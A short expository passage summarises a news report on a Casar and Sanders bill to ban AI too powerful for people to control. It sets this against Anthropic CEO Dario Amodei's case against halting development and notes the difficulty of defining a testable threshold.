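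Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers stopping development neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he believes safe development is possible. Under a ban, regulators would not have to estimate how much harm each new model adds, but lawmakers would still have to define "too powerful to control" in terms an inspector could test before the model is built.
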